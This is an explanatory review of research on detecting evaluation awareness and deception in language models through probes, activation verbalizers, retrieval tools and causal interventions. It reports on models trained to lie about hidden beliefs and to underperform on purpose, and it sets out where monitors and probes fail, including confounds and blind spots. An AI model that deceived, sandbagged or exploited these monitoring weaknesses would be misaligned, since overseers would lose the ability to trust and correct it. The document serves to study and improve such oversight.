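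The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and math. The ordinary messages were the first messages of chats in the ShareGPT collection. Devbunova took the free-form tests from the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. To create examples of ordinary use in benchmark format, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

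Devbunova trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of the prompt. The main results come from layer 24, counting from zero. Benchmark questions were originally longer than chat messages (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova sampled messages to match their lengths, which left 1,076 of each. The standard probe was trained on these two groups alone, and the paired probe on all four groups, where format no longer predicted the label.

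| Share classified as "evaluation" | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently responded to the template. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formality was not the cause. Some early rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the error rate for multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the template's effect. The standard probes had error rates of 94–95% at every reported layer, from 8 to 31.

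The improvement from 94.5% to 7.2% comes from an unequal comparison. The standard probe was not trained on any rewritten messages, while the paired probe was trained on other prompts of the same four kinds. The paired probe's low error therefore does not show how it would handle a format absent from its training data.

The paired probe may rely on a new shortcut, although *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the paired design as recovering a genuine signal of context. Every free-form test prompt came from MuTual, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote every ordinary prompt in benchmark format. A probe that recognized these two sources would do well even if it detected nothing about being tested. The 100% for MuTual makes this shortcut more likely, since one opening line of everyday dialogue gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts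 from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation.

As in the Kyle case, the labels record where a prompt came from, not how the model represented it. In some of the 94.5%, the probe could therefore have correctly detected how the model represented the prompt but been scored as wrong about who sent it. The experiment shows that the usual probe accuracy is poor evidence of evaluation awareness, but Devbunova does not claim that models lack it. The study covers only linear probes on one small model.

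Heidari and colleagues control for format by building their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or a user asking for help. The probe is therefore less likely to rely on layout, but the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so it may learn to detect talk of testing. The Kyle scenario contains no such wording, so a probe of this kind would have to generalize to a suspicion the model formed from the plot.

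### Deception probes

For deception, it is often unclear which examples belong in which group. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and replicates the Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe's training data pair the same factual statements with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that call for either honesty or deception. Each statement stops five words early, and the probe trains on the last five tokens that remain. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of a set of ordinary replies.

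According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this false-alarm rate. But the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across replies instead of each reply's average score. Correcting this error lowered detection on a set of role-playing prompts from 96% to 73.2%.

Even at the higher figure, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and also flag about 999 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right.

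Because the training pairs differ in their instructions, the probe may learn to detect a request for dishonesty instead of dishonesty itself. It may also depend on style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models were fragile to changes in style and traced this to narrow training data. Training on more varied styles brought the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Like Devbunova's paired training, this helps with a confound that someone has already identified, and it relies on correct labels.

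Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice may only have a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. To show that a model is deceiving strategically, researchers would have to change what it can infer about the other party's beliefs and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

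Many examples also rely on role-play. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but described itself snapping to attention, which suggests it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely send such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

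A prompt can even change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of it, whereas a request to stop role-playing almost always ended the characters it played in MASK. Gemini may simply have been obeying the prompt, but Smith and colleagues think this is unlikely because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini did come to believe it was Qwen, it would be wrong to label its claim to be Qwen a "lie".

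Some researchers target knowing falsehoods instead, which avoids questions of intent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses replies from Liars' Bench, a collection of labeled lies and honest answers. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This still assumes that the instructions did not change the model's belief. It also misses other forms of deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false.

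The answer key can be wrong as well. One part of Liars' Bench gives hazardous multiple-choice questions a harmful framing to press models to answer incorrectly. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for Llama 3.3 70B's replies, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model could also be wrong, but some of the replies labelled as lies were probably correct answers.

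Labels based on the chain of thought are clearer, since a model sometimes writes there that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels deception as honest whenever the model does not write down its intent, and that a probe could succeed on such data by detecting words about deceiving. The data therefore cannot test a probe where it would be most useful, when the transcript does not reveal the deception.

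### Lies with a verified belief

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model reasons that the user is female and translates "I went" into French with the feminine "allée", but when asked about the user's gender, it answers that it has no information. To check that the models hadn't just memorized responses, the researchers gave them new tasks where the belief mattered. The gender models built from one base model acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built from the other did so in 78%. Models trained to underperform at math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions.

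The Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the original base models when they were prompted to lie about trivia, but only 0.52, close to chance, on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated them. A second probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65 in balanced accuracy.

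Training was not the only cause, because the Apollo probe was also at chance when Cooney and colleagues gave an original base model the gender secret in a system prompt. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 in the same test. The Apollo probe had learned something that did not carry over to this kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly notes that detectors often fail to transfer between types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

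A language model that read the trained models' transcripts, including their reasoning, reached 0.82 and beat both probes. Cooney and colleagues caution that this result is partly an artifact, because they kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

The probes look better on models that do not write out their reasoning. When Llama 3.3 70B had instructions to lie about trivia, the transcript reader scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84. This gap is not clear evidence of uplift, because the researchers had removed the system prompt containing the instructions from the reader's copy. Llama still had that prompt when it answered, so its activations can reflect the instructions. A reader with the whole transcript would also have seen the instruction to lie.

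## Tools that describe activations in words

A probe tests for one property, which researchers have to choose in advance and illustrate with labeled examples. A verbalizer produces sentences, so its output can include something nobody thought to look for. This helps in an audit, because investigators often begin with only a vague idea of why a model behaved oddly. But a verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can produce plausible sentences from very little evidence.

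### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizer is an unmodified copy of the target model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Patchscopes. Researchers run the target model on a text and save one token's activation. They then give the copy an interpretation prompt such as "The official currency of x" and replace its activation at "x" with the saved one. If the saved activation came from a phrase about New Zealand, the copy should complete the sentence as if "x" were New Zealand. SelfIE, another method from 2024, also inserts activations into a prompt.

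Inserting an activation into a second copy of the same model needs no training, since the same list of numbers plays the same role in both copies. Reading one model's activations with a different model requires a trained mapping between them. Researchers must also choose which layer of the copy receives the activation. Li and colleagues followed earlier work and tried every layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B gives 32 outputs per activation. They counted an answer as correct if any of the outputs contained it, which allows up to 32 guesses per question.

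### Training on questions with known answers

An ordinary model isn't trained on prompts that contain activations from a later layer. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a model on such prompts. Its training data come from conversations where an instruction fixes some property of the assistant's replies. In one, the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers save the activations and train the verbalizer to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. They know from the instruction that the correct answer mentions quantum paradoxes. The verbalizer receives the activations of every token in the text at one layer, whereas Patchscopes uses a single token.

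Karvonen and colleagues extended this method in 2025 with activation oracles. They also trained the oracles to answer classification questions, such as the topic or sentiment of a text, and to reconstruct text from activations. An investigator can ask an oracle any question, including whether the target model's activations represent the situation as a test.

Researchers can only train an oracle on answers they already know, so one trained on topics and instructions has to generalize to a model's suspicions. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Li and colleagues gave a LatentQA verbalizer activations from a phrase about a New Zealand coin. The verbalizer corrected a prompt that tentatively suggested the forint, answering that the currency was the New Zealand dollar, but it agreed with a prompt that asserted the currency must be the shekel.

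Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble with oracles they trained on Opus 4.6. Simple rewording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

### Scoring a description by reconstruction

NLAs need neither a question nor an answer key. The verbalizer receives one activation in a fixed prompt, in the position of a word, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second model, the reconstructor, then rebuilds the activation from these snippets. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimizes the average squared error

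L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences over all the numbers in the activation, and E averages over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

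Both models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Without preparation, a copy writes nonsense about activations, so researchers first train both models on text summaries. They cut texts off at random points and save the last token's activation, and Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes each text up to the cut. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

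Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty that limits how far its writing drifts. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. The final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

At that level, the reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variance. A state that changes the activation only slightly could be part of what is missing, even if it matters a great deal for safety.

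The warm start may also affect how the descriptions sound. Claude wrote the summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends, so the verbalizer began by imitating Claude's guesses about another model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats to limit them. Later training can correct a wrong guess only if the correction improves the reconstruction.

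### Where a correct description can come from

Suppose the target model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer given only the activation describes someone from Pakistan. The verbalizer might have recovered the name and used its own knowledge of where such names are common, or the target model might itself have represented Pakistan. If the text had mentioned Pakistan, the verbalizer might have just recovered the word. The description would be the same in all three cases, but it is evidence about the target model's state only if it came from that state, and not from the input text or the verbalizer's knowledge.

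These sources are especially hard to separate when the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because the two share nearly all their knowledge. In the Kyle case, the verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6. It might have recovered the outline of the plot from the activation and added that the scene seemed contrived because Opus 4.6 tends to describe such plots that way. The description would then be an informed and possibly correct guess about the target's reaction rather than a reading of the target's state.

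Using a different model as the verbalizer would help, but this has worked badly so far. Ministral-8B, which Li and colleagues trained to read Llama's activations, answered between 0% and 20% of questions correctly in each of six categories. Llama scored between 41% and 84% when reading its own activations.

### What a reader of the text can answer

Those six categories were a standard test for verbalizers. Each question is about a fact related to something in the text, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the maker of a product. Li and colleagues ran the test with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They also added a baseline that earlier work had lacked, in which the same model received only the text and the question, with no access to activations.

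| Average accuracy over six categories | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The scoring put the text-only model at a disadvantage because the answer had to appear within 20 tokens and chat models tend to be wordy. The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. Llama's average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the jobs sequentially instead of in parallel on separate GPUs.

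The LatentQA verbalizer beat the text-only model in two categories on Llama, scoring 0.84 against 0.76 on athletes' sports and 0.66 against 0.59 on their positions. On Ministral, the text-only model did better on sports. The verbalizer and the text-only model had equal averages, so this test cannot show whether the verbalizer ignored the target's state.

A verbalizer is not given the text, though, so Li and colleagues also tested whether it could recover the text from activations. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset to turn activations back into the text that produced them. When the model was given the activations of every token, its reconstructions were nearly word for word. A copy of Llama with no additional training then read only these reconstructions and averaged 0.64 on the six categories, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer.

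A single activation gave a much rougher result. The inversion model reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure but names the wrong stadium. Answers based on these rough reconstructions still averaged about 0.31, compared with about 0.10 for Patchscopes limited to one layer and one guess. NLAs also read one activation at a time. Their descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts were longer, so they cannot reproduce a whole text, but they sometimes quote sentences from it.

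### Facts about people who do not exist

Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had, so that they could separate its knowledge from the verbalizer's. They made up 72 people, each with a country, a favorite food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game, and trained target models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. In one version, the attributes fit the name, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In a shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In a fantasy version, everything is invented. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

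The target model then read "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the verbalizer had to complete a sentence about one of the attributes. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

| Target's training data | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented people and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

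A verbalizer can beat a text-only baseline without reporting what the target knows. The 0.72 in the first row is twice the text-only score, but the shuffled version suggests that the gap does not come from privileged information. When Li and colleagues compared the LatentQA verbalizer's answers for the shuffled model with the original, plausible countries, 94% matched. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was from France, but the verbalizer kept saying he was from Pakistan. The verbalizer may just be better than the baseline at giving a short, direct guess.

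Both methods scored zero on every attribute of the invented people, although the target had learned most of these facts. When Li and colleagues had the target complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it gave the right country 86% of the time, and its accuracy across the six attributes ranged from 50% to 92%.

This doesn't establish that the facts were in the activations the verbalizers read. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text requires it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require a country. To check, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probes were 18% to 38% accurate on people left out of their training. Random guessing among ten equally common answers would be 10% accurate, so the probes are only weak evidence that the activations contained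 the facts. The 94% is therefore stronger evidence against the verbalizers than the zeros, because it shows that they made definite claims that contradict what the target had learned.

In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the invented world and had it read activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered that world. A faithful description could not include any facts about the invented world, so the score should have been zero. The LatentQA verbalizer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses among ten or fewer possible answers probably explain some of this, but the verbalizers still attributed facts to a model that did not have them.

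One variation did reveal some of the target's state. The target was given a list of someone's attributes ending in "Their name is", so it had to recall the name. A Patchscopes verbalizer that had learned different attributes for the same people recovered part of the name up to 14% of the time in the last layers, but never the full name. Li and colleagues point out that the target was about to write the first name anyway. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into next-token predictions, would show this more simply.

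These findings cover only models with about 8 billion parameters, tested mostly on question answering, and verbalizers that predate activation oracles and NLAs. Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that verbalizers can work, and suggest testing them on questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently. If the verbalizer's answer changes to the target's when it receives the target's activations, it must be using them.

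### Why oracles can find a trained secret

Later evidence suggests that verbalizers can report things that only the target has learned. Bersia and Gaintseva cite Karvonen and colleagues' finding that activation oracles can recover information that was fine-tuned into a model and appears nowhere in the input. In their own experiments, they used models trained to hint at a secret word. An oracle trained only on activations from the ordinary Qwen3-8B named the word in 93% of cases when these models were giving a clue. The oracle could not have worked out the word from general knowledge alone. It could have inferred the word from the clue, but recovery also stayed strong when the models wrote controlled or uninformative text.

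These experiments differ from Li and colleagues' in several ways. The secrets were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book", words the oracle had already seen, whereas a verbalizer that has never seen "Veloria" is unlikely to produce it. Each model had also been trained to use one secret repeatedly, so it probably kept that secret more active than a model would keep a stranger's favorite food. The oracle read activations from the model's reply, often while the model was using the secret, and not from an introduction alone. Activation oracles also train on a wider range of tasks than LatentQA verbalizers.

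Neither study separates these explanations. The results are compatible if a verbalizer can report a state that the target model is actively using and that the verbalizer has a word for, but otherwise relies on its own knowledge. A suspicion of being tested would meet the second condition, because any chatbot can write about tests. The tool is supposed to find out whether the target is actively using such a suspicion.

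### Oracles that learn to leave out a word

Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether training an oracle on the model it will inspect improves the oracle. They used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep one of the five words secret. Half of the versions gave clues without saying the word, and the other half refused to reveal anything. They trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, using the same training tasks for all of them, so the oracles differed only in which model supplied the activations.

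These are the results for the clue-giving models whose training data consisted entirely of secret-keeping examples:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on the model under inspection made the oracle much worse at finding that model's secret. A general decline in the oracle's ability to interpret activations does not fully explain this. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse.

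The information seems to reach the oracle but get lost before it answers. A linear probe on one of the oracle's late layers identified the secret far more often than the 20% expected by chance. The probe might have succeeded by recognizing which fine-tuned model the activations came from, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for similar probes on the target models. They got better evidence by removing the changes that training had made to the oracle, one group of layers at a time. The probability of the secret word rose most when they did this to layers 18 to 23.

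Bersia and Gaintseva have not identified the computation responsible. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore the trace the secret leaves, because that trace is in almost all of its training activations while the correct answers are about other things. The effect was clearest in the models that gave clues. Every oracle did worse on the models that refused, and the differences were smaller. The study covers only one base model and five words.

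An NLA could develop a similar blind spot for a different reason. If a state adds the same amount to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add that amount to every output, so mentioning the state in a description does not improve the reconstruction. The FVE would not reveal the omission either, because it measures variation around the average activation. An NLA could therefore fail to mention a constant hidden aim, although one did surface a planted aim in one audit. A suspicion that appears only in staged scenes would vary from text to text, so mentioning it could improve the reconstruction.

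### Looking up similar activations

A different worry is that trained tools mostly match new activations to ones from their training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested this with HARP, a system that needs no training. They ran Gemma-2-9B on about 3,900 documents and stored 26 million activations, each with a snippet of the text around its token. To interpret a new activation, GPT-4o mini looks up the most similar stored activations and reads their snippets. If many of the snippets are about music, for example, it averages the matching activations to get a direction for music, removes that direction from the new activation, and searches again for the next theme. GPT-4o mini is never given the text that produced the new activation.

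Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public SAE and a public activation oracle for the same model family. The scores for hidden information come from models trained either to keep a word secret or to assume that the user is male or female without saying so.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
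| Finding a secret word or a related word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the assumed gender of the user | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also did better at listing the main themes of legislative summaries and Wikipedia passages, with coverage 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. It did poorly on the legislative summaries at first because its database contained few legal texts, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some. They see this flexibility as an advantage, since a trained tool would need retraining, but it also means that only HARP was corrected for the comparison.

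According to the abstract, HARP outperforms the other tools at eliciting secrets, but this is true of the user's gender and not of the secret words. Still, HARP came within 7 percentage points of the oracle on secret words with a single lookup. The oracle may therefore succeed at this task largely by recognizing what an activation resembles.

The detection results are weaker evidence about retrieval. For the detection task, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences with and without the concept, ran them through the target model and built a probe from the difference in activations. It then scored each text by its highest-scoring token, while the oracle received one average activation for the whole text. HARP's advantage could come from the probe or from scoring individual tokens.

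Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained tools do not yet extract insights beyond their training data. Their experiment does not quite test this, because HARP's database was a sample of general text, not the data used to train the oracle or the SAE. It does show that anyone who claims a verbalizer has learned to interpret activations needs to compare it with a simple lookup baseline.

HARP's success is consistent with the presence claim, because the agent could not see the model's prompt or reply and so had to get the secret word from the activation. It is still unclear how much a trained verbalizer adds when the finding is more complicated than a word or a theme.

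### Checks on what NLAs write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs for several ways a description could be misleading. One is that the two models could develop a hidden code, using word choice or order as signals that mean nothing to a human reader, because training rewards only reconstruction. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

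To look for subtler codes, the researchers rewrote finished descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or rewriting it to be coherent caused a large drop, but both changes also remove content. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words, though a description without hidden codes can still be wrong.

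They also compared the descriptions with SAE features active on the same text and generally found strong agreement. This agreement is useful evidence that a concept is present in the activation, but SAE features tend to be broad, and NLA claims are often more specific. For example, a feature for deception could support a description's mention of deception without supporting its account of who is deceiving whom.

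Another set of tests checked whether descriptions recovered facts that the researchers could anticipate about an activation. Scores on all five tests rose during NLA training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably score high on all five tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, and do not present the scores as evidence for the added-information claim.

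The most direct test of confabulation was to check the descriptions' claims about the input text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted these claims and judged, with occasional mistakes, whether the text supported them. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction (measured by FVE) improved. This is surprising if false claims make reconstruction worse.

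Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Li and colleagues' inversion model made a similar error when it replaced one stadium with another. The single activation may have lacked some of the text's details, leaving the verbalizer to fill in plausible ones.

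Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. A claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier tokens, so they trust recurring claims more. But neighboring tokens have nearly the same context, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so a mistaken guess about the context could recur too. Ten repetitions are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent readings.

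A further check was to delete one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims did more than deleting unrelated ones. This suggests the reconstructor makes some use of what is true. The results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was correct.

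Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that these findings about confabulation cover claims about the input text, not about the model's thinking. A verbalizer might be more or less reliable about the model's thinking than about details of the text, so its error rate on one can't be inferred from its error rate on the other.

The rules of thumb are also less helpful for claims about a model's thinking. The suspicion that the scene with Kyle is contrived, for example, is a broad theme that could recur at many tokens whether it came from Opus 4.6 or from the verbalizer.

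## Interventions on steps the model computes but does not write

A model can hardly answer some questions without first working out an intermediate result. If it has to answer in one word, it never writes that result, but researchers know what it should be. They can therefore check whether a tool finds it, whereas nobody can compare a description of Opus 4.6's suspicion with the suspicion itself. Researchers can also change the intermediate result inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

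### A question with an unwritten middle step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model wrote "Austin" without mentioning Texas. The researchers used an attribution method and found features for Texas that responded to "Dallas" and contributed to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

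The swap was necessary because a correct answer doesn't prove that the model took the middle step. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model could learn to go straight from one to the other. Lindsey and colleagues found both a direct route and one through Texas. The swap showed that the route through Texas had enough influence to change the answer.

This is good evidence for the presence and use claims but no evidence for the added-information claim, because readers can infer Texas from the question. Most tests with a known middle step have this limitation, since researchers know the step only because the question determines it.

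### Removing, swapping and adding

Researchers can intervene on a state by removing it, swapping it for another, or adding it where it was absent. Elazar and colleagues developed a method of removal in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. If the probe's weights are w, they changed each activation h to

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

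This removed everything the probe was using, so the probe gave every activation the same score. They then trained another probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words.

Removing almost anything from an activation does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT relied on that property. High probe accuracy can therefore be evidence that a property is present in the activations without being evidence that the model uses it.

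If removing a state changes behavior more than removing random directions does, this supports the claim that the model uses the state. If behavior does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might not use the state, or it might hold a copy in another layer or in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

A swap tests a more specific prediction. Damage could easily stop a model from answering "Austin", but would rarely make it answer "Sacramento". A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence for the use claim, and it also supports the presence claim if it replaces something that was already in the activation.

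Adding a direction to a model's activations shows only that the model can respond to it. A strong enough direction for French might make a model write French whether or not it had already represented anything about France. The experiment shows how later layers use the direction, but not whether the model represents the same thing in an ordinary run.

### Swapping the middle step in many questions

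Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran such swaps on many questions in recent Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. They found these directions by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the words the model produces at that point or later, and averaging the effects over a thousand texts. An activation that points strongly along the "spider" direction generally makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

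To exchange two words inside an activation, they computed

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V holds the two words' directions, c holds the amount of each in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate word with a random one of the same type made the matching answer the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

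The swap might have worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", in which case the researchers would have been inserting the answer rather than the middle step. To check this, they compared the layers at which swapping the middle step and swapping the answer took effect. The middle-step swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the number of legs.

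Using the J-lens is also somewhat circular, because it picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore represented each middle step without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step through different clues and subtracting the average over all the steps. They then split this representation into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped this swap from affecting the relevant J-lens directions in later layers.

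Most of the information a probe detects about a middle step may therefore have little to do with how the model uses that step. A tool could describe this information correctly and still explain poorly why the model gave its answer.

The success rates above come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. There is less outside evidence, though *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model.

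### Swaps that create their own signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed along a direction that does not normally affect the answer. For example, suppose one number in an activation is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. Changing a second number would change the answer, but that number is always 0 in ordinary text. The activation is then (1, 0) for Texas and (−1, 0) for California.

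Now suppose researchers try to turn California into Texas by swapping the activation's position along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1). Giving the California activation the Texas position means adding (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Austin". The researchers' own intervention put that signal there, so the swap only appears to show where the model keeps the state.

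Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Although the two groups disagree about how common illusions are, researchers can test for them by checking whether the part of a direction that affects the answer also varies in ordinary text.

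J-lens swaps are probably less vulnerable to this problem, which arises only when a direction mixes a part that later layers use with a part that they do not. J-lens directions come from effects on the output, so they should contain little of the unused part. An ordinary J-lens swap also exchanges amounts already in the activation, so it cannot insert more of "ant" than there was of "spider".

A swap does little when the original concept is barely present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swaps across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and most failures occurred where the original concept had been weak. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101, but at that strength the swap can insert more of a concept than the model had represented.

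### Steps that are present but unused

A state that affects one task may not affect another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. When asked for the language, the model then answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when the passage switched to another language partway through.

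The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, across eight passages. A tool that reported "Spanish" would have been right about the activation's contents every time, but this representation affected the answer in only some of the tasks. Continuing in Spanish also requires information about the language, which the model must have used in another form.

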